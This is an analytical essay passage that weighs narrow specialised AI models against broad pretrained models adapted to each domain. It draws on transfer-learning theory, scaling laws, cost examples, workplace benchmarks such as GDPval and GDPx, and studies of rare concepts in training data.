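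Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after large language models had become widely used. He thought its abstract picture still held up, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers were adapting it to particular jobs through further training and instructions. He concluded that general capabilities make specialisation easier. He also accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that one broad system would be more complex to build than a set of services. He still expected the best products to combine several models.

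In 2019 the metalearning system could start from a narrow model for a similar domain, such as the pear grader. By 2023 the usual starting point was a broad model. This change makes the plan more plausible, since the broad model may supply some of what a new domain's data lack. But the plan no longer supports the strongest claim, that models trained from scratch on separate domains would be enough.

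### Finite resources

More recently, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defended specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who previously led AI research at Meta. They argue that a system with finite energy can't be excellent at everything. If it spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it at those.

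This is true if learning one task doesn't help with the others. But suppose that training a specialist takes one unit of resources, and that 90% of what it learns would be useful for any of a thousand tasks. Training a thousand separate specialists would take 1,000 units. A single system would need 0.9 units to learn the shared part once and 0.1 for each task, or 100.9 in total. The argument from finite resources therefore depends on how much real tasks have in common, and an infinite list of arbitrary tasks isn't a good guide to that.

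Tasks can also interfere with each other when one model learns them all. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure. When they don't, the tasks may compete for the model's limited capacity or require opposite changes to the same weights. If grading pears requires a certain weight to go up and grading quinces requires it to go down, training on both at once may leave it at a value that suits neither. This is one way negative transfer can happen.

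The paper's main example is protein folding. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, became far more accurate than earlier systems because its developers chose its design and training for that one task. The paper argues that an AI system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match a protein specialist, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. That exception is broad, because it includes a single large model that sends different inputs to different specialised parts.

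AlphaFold shows how good a narrow model can be when its developers have a well-defined task and suitable data. But it is little evidence about coverage, because a thousand excellent narrow models could still leave large gaps between them.

Goldfeder and colleagues aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is AI that can adapt to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They don't propose building this as a collection of isolated models. They would measure progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills. They say a system needs generic knowledge to do this, and they suggest getting it through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting hidden parts of it from the rest. They also favour world models, which let a system simulate the effects of possible actions.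 They expect the best systems to combine several kinds of model, and they don't think any one architecture will be best for everything.

Despite the title, their position is therefore quite close to Drexler's in 2023. They and Drexler both want specialists for particular jobs that also draw on knowledge from outside those jobs. The paper's general arguments can't establish how well specialists perform against broad models.

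### General or universal?

LeCun had made part of this case on a podcast in December 2025, when he said there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialised and only have the illusion of being general. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't remember enough of the possible lines of play.

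Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system in practice has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and foundation models approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

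Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they do distinguish universal intelligence from general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people can do neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, it has limited memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

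A system could fail on almost every possible problem and still handle almost every problem that anyone will ever have. If a case consists of just 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible cases. Each way of labelling all of those cases yes or no is a different problem, and the number of such labellings has more than 300,000 digits. No brain or computer could store more than a tiny fraction of them, but nearly all are patternless, like the results of a million coin tosses, and nobody has any reason to learn them.

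Hassabis's claim about what is possible in theory doesn't settle much either. A system that could learn a task with unlimited data and time is little help to a jam maker who has a few hundred photographs and wants an answer this week. Both sides agree that a practical system has to suit the problems it will be used on. Whether narrow models can cover those problems depends on how much the problems have in common.

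### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which has several versions. In the version for classification, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen if every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely.

Suppose a shop sells each kind of fruit either by weight or by the piece. A model learns that the shop sells apples and pears by weight, and must predict how it sells quinces and medlars, which the model has never seen. There are four possibilities. The table gives the number of correct predictions, out of two, for three models that make different guesses.

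| How the shop really sells them | Guess: both by weight | Guess: both by the piece | Guess: quinces by weight, medlars by the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by weight | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Quinces by weight, medlars by the piece | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Quinces by the piece, medlars by weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both by the piece | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all labellings are equally likely, the labels in the data carry no information about the labels of other cases, so no method can do better than chance on those cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this proof. With two possible labels, every model gets half the answers right on average, including one that predicts unfamiliar fruit will be the opposite of familiar fruit. With ten labels, every model would be wrong 90% of the time on average.

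Lattimore and Hutter point out that this assumption is strange, because it implies that after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. In the shop, similar fruit will probably follow the same rule. If the first row of the table has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, the model that guesses "both by weight" will be right 80% of the time on average, the model that guesses "both by the piece" 20%, and the third model 50%.

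The theorem applies just as much within a narrow domain as across domains, although people often cite it as a reason to build a separate model for each one. Averaged over every possible way of labelling fruit, a fruit specialist does no better than chance. A model does well because its assumptions suit the problems it is given. Those assumptions might be specific to fruit, which favours a specialist, or hold in nearly every domain, which favours a broad system. The theorem supports neither approach unless we specify which problems the world contains.

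Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems from very different domains share a precise kind of simplicity, which is low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million ones in a row, while the results of a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the list itself. Simple data are extremely rare, since at most about one in a million strings of a given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried.

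They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even outside the domains people designed them for. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then used them to train networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new data. In another, the language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to sequences of numbers that came from simple rules.

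These results are evidence against the idea that each domain needs a specially designed learning method. But they don't show that one trained model can serve every domain, since the researchers trained the image networks separately on each table. If anything, they make Drexler's metalearning system more plausible, because it could use much the same method to train a model for each new domain. Goldblum and colleagues also found that automatically choosing the best of many methods by testing each on data held back from training lowers accuracy only slightly. The system could therefore try many methods for the jam maker without needing an expert on quinces.

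A system that prefers simple rules would still need the right data. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits its examples. Its task is to label the sixteen four-digit strings of zeros and ones, from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. If the learner sees the labels of only the first eight strings, which all begin with 0, the simplest rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If it sees the labels of a random half of the strings, it will very probably find the right rule. A preference for simplicity can't make up for data drawn from only one part of the range, so a system that had seen only pears could choose a simple and sensible rule about ripeness and still be wrong about quinces.

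### Changing the circumstances

People can also change the circumstances so that a narrow model is good enough. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping". The makers of a dishwasher, for instance, built a closed box in which spraying hot water in all directions is enough, so the machine doesn't have to recognise a plate or find the sink.

Warehouses can do the same on a larger scale. The operator can put markers on the floor to show robots where they are, use standard-size bins and keep people out of the aisles. If a box falls in a robot's path, the robot can stop and wait for a person to move it. The robot doesn't have to handle every obstacle as long as it can detect that something is in the way.

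The supermarket could put its camera in a hood that fixes the light, angle and distance, and ask customers to take their fruit out of the bag. If those are four of the twelve factors in the earlier example, fixing them would reduce the number of combinations from 244,140,625 to 390,625. Or it could put a barcode on every piece of fruit, so the till would no longer need to recognise fruit. Whoever attached the barcodes would still have to tell a quince from a pear, but only once for a whole crate.

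This also offers an answer to the example of the biologist who needed a macrophage detector for her own lab's slides. If many labs agreed to prepare their slides the same way, one detector might serve them all. But the labs would have to give up some of their own methods, and the agreement would help only with tasks common enough to standardise.

Changing the circumstances to suit narrow models works best when one organisation controls the space and can refuse whatever doesn't fit. A warehouse, for example, can reject parcels of the wrong size. A hospital can remove some of the variation by standardising its scanners and forms, but it can't turn patients away because their combination of illnesses is unusual, so its models or staff will still have to deal with those cases.

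## The case for one broad model adapted to each domain

A hospital that can't turn unusual patients away could build its tools on a model trained on far more than the hospital's own records. The jam maker's quince grader, which was adapted from a pear grader, is a small-scale example of a similar approach. Advocates of broad pretrained models want to use a single model as the starting point for nearly every domain. Its success depends on what the model learns in pretraining and how much of that is useful for other tasks.

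### Features that other tasks can use

Pretraining a language model consists mostly of predicting the next word in a text. A program feeds the network the start of a passage from a large collection of text, such as "The quinces were still green, so she left them on the windowsill to", and the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the passage continues with "ripen" and the network gave that word only 2%, the program changes the weights to make "ripen" slightly more likely next time. It does this for billions of words. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word, so developers can use far more data than they could pay people to label.

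The network turns each word into a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using the words that came earlier. By a late layer, the list for the last word of that passage may reflect that the subject is fruit and that the fruit isn't ripe. Such a list is called a representation, and the properties it captures are called features. The network uses the same weights for recipes, court reports and computer code, so training favours features that help with many kinds of text.

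Many of these features are also useful for tasks other than predicting words. A developer who wants to separate customers' complaints from their orders can run each email through the pretrained network and classify its representation instead of the raw text. If the representation has 1,000 numbers, a simple classifier has only 1,001 weights to learn, one for each number and one to set the threshold, and it doesn't have to learn English from the company's emails. Similarly, people can pretrain an image model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then retrain only its final layers for a new task. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) counts this among the most striking successes of the approach.

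But pretraining can't supply what its data doesn't contain. No amount of public text will reveal how one particular lab prepares its slides.

### From fine-tuning to plain instructions

Retraining the final layers is the lightest kind of fine-tuning. A developer can also train all the weights on the new examples, which allows the features to shift towards the new domain. Either way, the result is a separate version of the model for one job, and someone has to gather the examples and run the training.

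The jam maker could avoid training by putting examples in the prompt, the input a user gives the model. She might attach six photographs of quinces with their grades and ask for the grade of a seventh. The weights stay the same, so the model has to infer the rule from the six examples, and she has to send them again with every request. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) treats this as a learning method that the network acquires during training. In the paper's experiments, the method worked on new tasks even after training on a fairly small number of tasks, and it worked better when the new task was similar to the training tasks. According to the paper, it may also fail on prompts longer than any used in training.

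A user can also adapt the model with instructions alone, without examples, by writing that a ripe quince is yellow all over. This method takes the least effort, but it only works if the user can put the rule into words. A biologist who can tell a macrophage from a dot that looks like one may not be able to say how she does it.

In 2018, language researchers were starting to pretrain one model and fine-tune a copy of it for each task. In 2019, GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning. GPT-3, a much larger model released in 2020, could often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) reports that a few examples raised GPT-3's scores by 10 to 15 points on SuperGLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

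### Sharing the cost of learning

The theory behind this predates the models. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) is about a learner given a stream of related tasks, such as recognising each character in a script. A first step that removes small rotations and shifts would help with every character, so a learner could learn that step from some characters and reuse it for the rest. In an experiment Baxter describes, a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters worked unchanged for learning 2,600 others.

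For features in a neural network, he shows that the number of examples each task needs is proportional to a + b/n. Here n is the number of tasks the network learns together, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b reflects how complex the features could be. As n increases, b is spread over more tasks, so the number of examples each task needs falls towards a.

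Suppose 500 tasks share a part that takes 1,000,000 examples to learn, and each task also has its own part that takes 1,000. Learning each task separately takes 1,001,000 examples per task, or 500.5 million in total. Learning them together takes 1,000,000 examples for the shared part and 500,000 for the rest, or 1.5 million in total, which is 3,000 per task.

The 501st task matters most for coverage. Tripuraneni and colleagues study a learner that first trains on t tasks, with n examples of each, to find a shared representation. It then keeps the representation fixed and learns a new task from m fresh examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error on the new task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

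(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)] + √[C(F) / m]

C(H) is the complexity of the shared representation, C(F) is the complexity of the part specific to each task, and ν (nu) measures how varied the training tasks are. The first term is the error from an inaccurate representation, and it shrinks as the total number of training examples, n × t, increases. The second is the error from having few examples of the new task. With enough training data, only the second term matters, and it doesn't contain C(H). In the example, the 501st task would need about 1,000 examples instead of 1,001,000. A domain with a few thousand recorded cases would have far too few to train a model from scratch, but enough to adapt one that starts with the shared part.

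In one of the paper's applications, each input contains d numbers, but only r combinations of them matter for any of the tasks. The number of examples needed for a new task is proportional to r, whereas a learner starting from scratch needs a number proportional to d. If the inputs are photographs of 10,000 pixels and ten combinations matter, r is 10 and d is 10,000. The full theorems include constants as large as 4,096, so they are more useful for estimating how data requirements grow than for calculating how many photographs a task needs.

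### When the saving disappears

The worked example assumes that all 500 tasks share the entire expensive part. If they share only some of it, the model has to learn the rest separately for each task.

| Share of the 1,000,000 examples that serves all tasks | Examples needed for 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 6.5 million |
| 90% | 51.4 million |
| 50% | 251 million |
| None | 500.5 million |

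When the tasks share 90%, they still need far less data than they would separately, but 34 times as much as when they share everything. At 50%, they need about half the data they would need separately. The argument for a broad model therefore requires that most jobs share most of what takes a lot of data to learn, not just that they have something in common.

The training tasks must also be varied. If 500 tasks about fruit all depend on colour and shape, a network can do every one perfectly without using texture. Its representation may then contain nothing useful for telling fuzzy quinces from smooth ones, and another million examples of the old tasks won't help. In the formula, ν would be zero and the bound would guarantee nothing. If ν is 0.1 instead of 1, the first term is ten times as large, and it takes a hundred times as many training examples to bring it back to its original size.

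Baxter assumed that the training tasks and later tasks come from the same family, but not that the training tasks are varied in this way. In his result, the number of training tasks that guarantees good features for new ones grows in proportion to b, so it could be very large. Tripuraneni and colleagues need fewer tasks because their assumption rules out the case where all the training tasks happen to be alike.

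The proofs also assume that every task has the same distribution of inputs, so that only the correct answers differ, and that the network can express the true shared representation. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly when a model moves from web pages to hospital notes. The proofs also keep the representation fixed, leaving fine-tuning to future work. Language models fit the theory only loosely for another reason, which is that pretraining on text is formally a single task. We could treat predicting the next word of a recipe and of a legal contract as different tasks, but nobody chose these tasks so that together they would cover whatever a later user needs.

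The theory therefore explains how a broad model could save data, but how much it saves in practice is a matter for experiment.

### How much data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez and colleagues measured this for one pair of domains, English text and the programming language Python. They trained language models of many sizes in three ways. Some learned Python from scratch, some learned from text first and then from Python, and some learned first from an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to predict Python equally well. They call this quantity the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

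D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python. D_F is the number of characters in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that only encode its vocabulary and word positions. The exponent α measures how quickly the transfer grows with more fine-tuning data, and β measures how quickly it grows with model size. The researchers interpret a smaller α as a sign that the two domains are closer. The constant k sets the overall scale. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

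For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives a D_T of about 142 million characters. Pretraining on text is therefore equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the developer has. (The paper's graph of this case shows roughly 1,000 times, so the formula is only an approximate fit.) With ten times as much Python, the formula's D_T increases by only half, and the multiple falls to about 72. Pretraining therefore helps most where data are scarcest, which is where critics of narrow models would want it to help.

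Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about as much as using a hundred times as much Python data. In the same experiments, models trained from scratch on a small dataset stopped improving beyond a certain size, while pretrained models kept improving as they grew. A developer who can't collect more examples can therefore start from a larger pretrained model instead.

The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of training on web text came from text that wasn't Python, although web text contains some Python. Before fine-tuning, the larger models did as well on Python as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of the text. To check whether the text already contained that much, the researchers added the same amount. If the text had already contained 0.3%, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it increased 4.5 times.

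Pretraining on other programming languages as well as text helped further. In the example above, the formula gives about 546 million characters, nearly four times the figure for pretraining on text alone. But the researchers considered the improvement modest and concluded that it is best to train entirely on the domain of interest when there is enough data. The formula also applies only when data are scarce, which they define as at most a tenth of the data a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible performance. With plenty of Python, pretraining made their smallest models worse.

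The experiments covered only one target domain and one type of network, so a radiologist can't take the factor of 475 as a forecast. The paper suggests that before paying for more data, she could fine-tune a model on 1% and then 10% of the data she already has and see how quickly it improves.

Later work has proposed a law with a different shape. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) predicts the error directly, from the amount of pretraining data, p, and the amount of fine-tuning data, f:

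error = (G + A × p^(−c)) × f^(−d) + E

E is the error that no amount of data removes. More pretraining shrinks the term that contains A but does not change G. Only fine-tuning data reduces G's contribution, so a large G means that the pretraining data is a poor substitute for examples from the domain.

Under the law, pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by the same factor whether the developer has 500 examples or 50,000, whereas in the formula from Hernandez and colleagues the factor falls as the data grow. The factor also has a ceiling of ((G + A)/G)^(1/d), however much pretraining the developer does. If A were three times G and d were 0.5, the ceiling would be 16, so the jam maker's 500 photographs could never be worth more than 8,000. The earlier formula doesn't include the amount of pretraining data, so it can't show such a limit. Under both laws, pretraining can substitute for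 missing data, but a developer who relied on the wrong one could badly misjudge how much it can replace.

### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

In 2023, Matthew Barnett objected to Drexler's plan by applying the idea of a shared cost to money. In his hypothetical, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to create and another $1 billion to adapt to each task.

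| Tasks automated | Separate models from scratch | One general model, adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The two approaches cost the same for a single task, but for a hundred tasks the general model lowers the average to about $11 billion per task. Barnett concluded that automation might happen suddenly. With separate models, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and slowly move on to the rest, whereas with a general model they could automate almost nothing until someone had paid the $999 billion, and almost everything soon afterwards. He added that generality comes in degrees, so the change might be less sudden than in the example.

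The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the general model cost $900 billion and each adaptation $100 billion, a hundred tasks would cost $10.9 trillion. That would still be much cheaper than separate models, but each further task would be a major investment. The example also assumes that a narrow model costs as much to build as a general one. If a narrow model cost $5 billion, a company would have to automate about 250 tasks before the general model became cheaper. Barnett accepted that training from scratch might make sense when training budgets are tiny, as most were in 2018. His argument concerns tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to do well at all, and it is much less persuasive for tasks such as recognising fruit at a till.

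He still expected specialised models to survive, because a general model costs more to run. A company that fine-tunes a model for one job will want to compress it as far as acceptable performance allows. If each request costs 1 cent on the general model and a tenth of a cent on a compressed one, and the compression costs $1 million, the company recovers that money after about 111 million requests. A translation service could reach that number, but the jam maker never would. How far a model can be compressed also depends on the job. Barnett thought a much smaller model could translate acceptably, but that a model doing the work of a chief executive, Ngo's example, might need as much breadth as possible.

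The specialists are adapted from a few broad models and may inherit their problems, which is a drawback for coverage. Two specialists fine-tuned from the same base are more likely to have the same blind spots than two narrow models that different people trained from scratch on different data. The separately trained models might fail on different cases, so one could catch some of the other's mistakes.

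### How broad is one model in late 2026?

By November 2026, a single model could rank near the top in very different fields. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, came first in tests of scientific research workflows and of building interactive 3D scenes, and in an early test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world. It was second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. These rankings compare it with other general models, so they show its breadth but not how it compares with a good specialist in any of these fields.

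*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes closer to testing whether a model can do many kinds of work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which.

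In that first round, the graders judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional on 47.6% of tasks. By December 2025, Arora (2025) was discussing a win rate of 70.9% in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain doesn't show how often the model now matches a professional, and the figure comes from the company that sells the model.

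Progress across occupations hasn't been uniform either. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test and found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points behind the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, the newer model would win about 44% of comparisons with the older one. GPT-6 Astra took only 24 steps per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

IBTimes UK also reports that, in OpenAI's results, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers scored higher than the general version on a test of legal assignments. This fits the plan of adapting one broad model to each domain.

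### What a complete brief leaves out

Matching a professional's finished document is much less than doing the professional's job. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual work and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, private personal information, a company's own software or communication with other people. Each task they included is a single request that comes with the full context. In real work, someone usually has to find out what the task is, as with most of the biologist's small jobs at the lab.

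The researchers tested how much this matters by cutting the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details like where in the files to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* similarly noted that models seemed weaker in occupations where people have to guess what a client really wants or make judgement calls that go beyond the data.

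Checking the work also takes time. GPT-5 finished a task in about four and a half minutes, while a professional took 404 minutes. But a professional needed 109 minutes to review the result, and GPT-5's work was better than the person's only 39% of the time. If the professional redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 11% less than doing the task without GPT-5. This calculation understates the time saved, because it counts work that equals the professional's as a failure. But it also leaves out the harm from rare, serious errors. Other experts who reviewed the tasks GPT-5 lost rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, which could mean a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

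Newer tests try to measure whether a model can find the context it needs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released one such test, GDPx, in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes the tasks in GDPx as long assignments in simulated workplaces, with a default limit of eight hours. In one task, a model has to find the facts about a company takeover in some 2,000 files. The best model on GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%, every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, and safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work on biology and cybersecurity.

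The low GDPx scores show that a model can write a good legal brief from complete instructions and still be unable to do a lawyer's assignment from a pile of files. Context alone doesn't explain the gap between 12% and GDPval's 70.9%, because the GDPx tasks are also harder and a model has to complete them, whereas GDPval measures whether a grader prefers the model's work to a person's. The low scores also don't favour narrow models, because nobody has shown that a set of them could do this work.

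GDPval also barely tests the long tail. Professionals wrote its tasks, about 30 for each occupation, to be representative of their work. Even if OpenAI had drawn all 1,320 tasks at random, a kind of case that makes up one in 20,000 tasks would have had only about a 6% chance of being included. A model could therefore fail on every such case and still get an excellent score.

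## Does broad training reach cases that are in no dataset?

A broad model's training data is finite too. It may include quinces, cholera and courtroom procedure, but sceptics argue that this only widens the range of cases the model can handle, and that outside that range it fails much as a narrow model does. In Drexler's picture, such a model would be one very large tile with gaps still around it.

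It is hard to check whether they're right, because the developers of leading models rarely publish their training data. When a model answers a strange question well, an outsider usually can't tell whether it worked the answer out or had seen something very similar. The most useful evidence comes from studies that count what was in the data and from tests on unpublished material.

### A world with no fixed distribution

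Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made the broadest sceptical case in their 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In a reply, Rapaport describes their distinction between logic systems and complex systems. A logic system follows strict rules, so mathematics can predict it almost exactly. Mathematical models fail for a complex system because averaging over times and places loses information about it, and its next step depends on more than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith count both the human brain and language as complex systems.

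For example, when someone answers "fine" in a conversation, the meaning may depend on a quarrel last winter, which averaging over every "fine" on the web leaves out. In their view, "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

This goes further than the argument from counting combinations. Estimates of the missing mass assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the data, so more data should reduce the share of new cases that the data doesn't cover, however slowly. Without a fixed distribution, that share might never fall, and text from the whole web would in principle be no better than one hospital's records.

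Rapaport replies that they have shown only that no known kind of mathematical model can do the job. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. To show that no mathematical model ever could do it, they would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They offer no such proof, and rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come.

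Rapaport also rejects Landgrebe and Smith's demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. People drive without that kind of reliability, so he thinks the important figure is the total number of serious accidents, even if the cars have some accidents of a kind that human drivers don't. People also get by with incomplete models of the world. A balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing, and would find the detail distracting.

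Landgrebe and Smith reply that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its predictions drift exponentially away from reality. But that is mainly a problem for a system that has to predict far ahead without new observations. If an error of 1 centimetre in a car's position doubles every second, it grows to about 10 metres in ten seconds. A driver who checks the position every second, to within a centimetre, is never wrong by more than 2 centimetres.

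Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible to begin collecting the data for a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT could arguably already respond this way, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. He shared their doubt that neural networks trained on statistics would be enough alone, and thought researchers would have to combine them with other methods, such as programs that reason with explicit rules. He cited Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on deep learning alone. Rapaport's claim is more modest than Landgrebe and Smith's, and researchers can test it.

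### The price of a rare concept

A broad model's training data may include too few examples of something for the model to learn it well. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, 2024) measured how the performance of image models depends on how often a concept appears in their training data.

Ten of the 34 models are versions of CLIP, and the other 24 generate pictures from text. CLIP trains on pictures from the web and their captions, and learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To identify a fruit in a photograph, a user writes phrases such as "a photo of a quince" and "a photo of a pear", and a program picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's. People call this "zero-shot" recognition because the user supplies no labelled examples, but the fruit isn't necessarily new to the model, since the web pictures may have included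 thousands of quinces.

The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including objects, birds, places and activities, and counted how often each appeared in five pretraining datasets. The largest of these had about 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. One program searched the captions for the concept and another searched the pictures, and a pair counted only if both found it. Captions alone would have been unreliable, because between 5% and 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, had no concept in common between the picture and its caption.

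Each time a concept's frequency grew by the same factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount. As a hypothetical example, if 100 pictures of quinces gave 30% accuracy and each tenfold increase added 10 points, reaching 80% would take 10 million pictures. If one web picture in 20,000 showed a quince, a developer would need 200 billion web pictures to get that many.

Models may do better on common concepts because their training data is more likely to contain pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests from a dataset of 200 million. Models trained on the rest were much less accurate, but they still did better on the more frequent concepts, and the trend had the same shape. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million artificial pairs whose mix of concepts was deliberately different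 from the web's. This makes it less likely that common concepts are simply easier to recognise.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the pretraining data. Mostly the same concepts were rare in datasets that different groups had gathered in different ways, and the correlations between the datasets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Collecting data from another website may therefore not help much, and two broad models from different companies could do poorly on many of the same rare concepts.

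The researchers then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, though, the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose, because each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. At that rate, if one model scored 80% on ImageNet and 60% on the rare concepts, a model that scored 90% on ImageNet should score about 76% on the rare concepts, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 14.

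These results support the sceptics' view of the image models of that time. They are weaker evidence about models in late 2026, which are much larger and can do more than match a picture to a phrase. A user can tell a current model that a quince is yellow, lumpy and covered in fine fuzz, which may make up for a shortage of pictures. Udandarao and colleagues found that detailed descriptions generally helped the image generators too, although the generators still got many rare concepts wrong.

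The study also doesn't show what happens to a concept that is entirely absent, because its trend lines use a logarithmic scale, which can't include zero. A straight line on that scale would predict ever worse performance as the frequency approached zero, but a model that can reason from a description or from similar things might do much better.

The image generators misrepresented some combinations of familiar concepts, such as pizza tossing and cricket bowling, though their training data presumably included plenty of pizzas. A picture of pizza tossing should show a cook spinning a disc of raw dough in the air, which a model can't work out from the meanings of "pizza" and "tossing" alone. A model can combine concepts correctly only if the result follows from the concepts themselves, or if it has learned the extra facts elsewhere.

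*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports limited transfer between legal skill and general reasoning in language models. The researchers gave six models 1,000 questions from the American bar exam and 240 general reasoning problems, some of which test whether the solver ignores base rates. This is weak evidence, partly because the models, which include GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, are long out of date. If each model counts as one data point, a correlation must also exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation between two skills also doesn't measure transfer. To measure it, researchers would have to train a model on law and test whether its general reasoning changed.

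### Learning a game that nobody has explained

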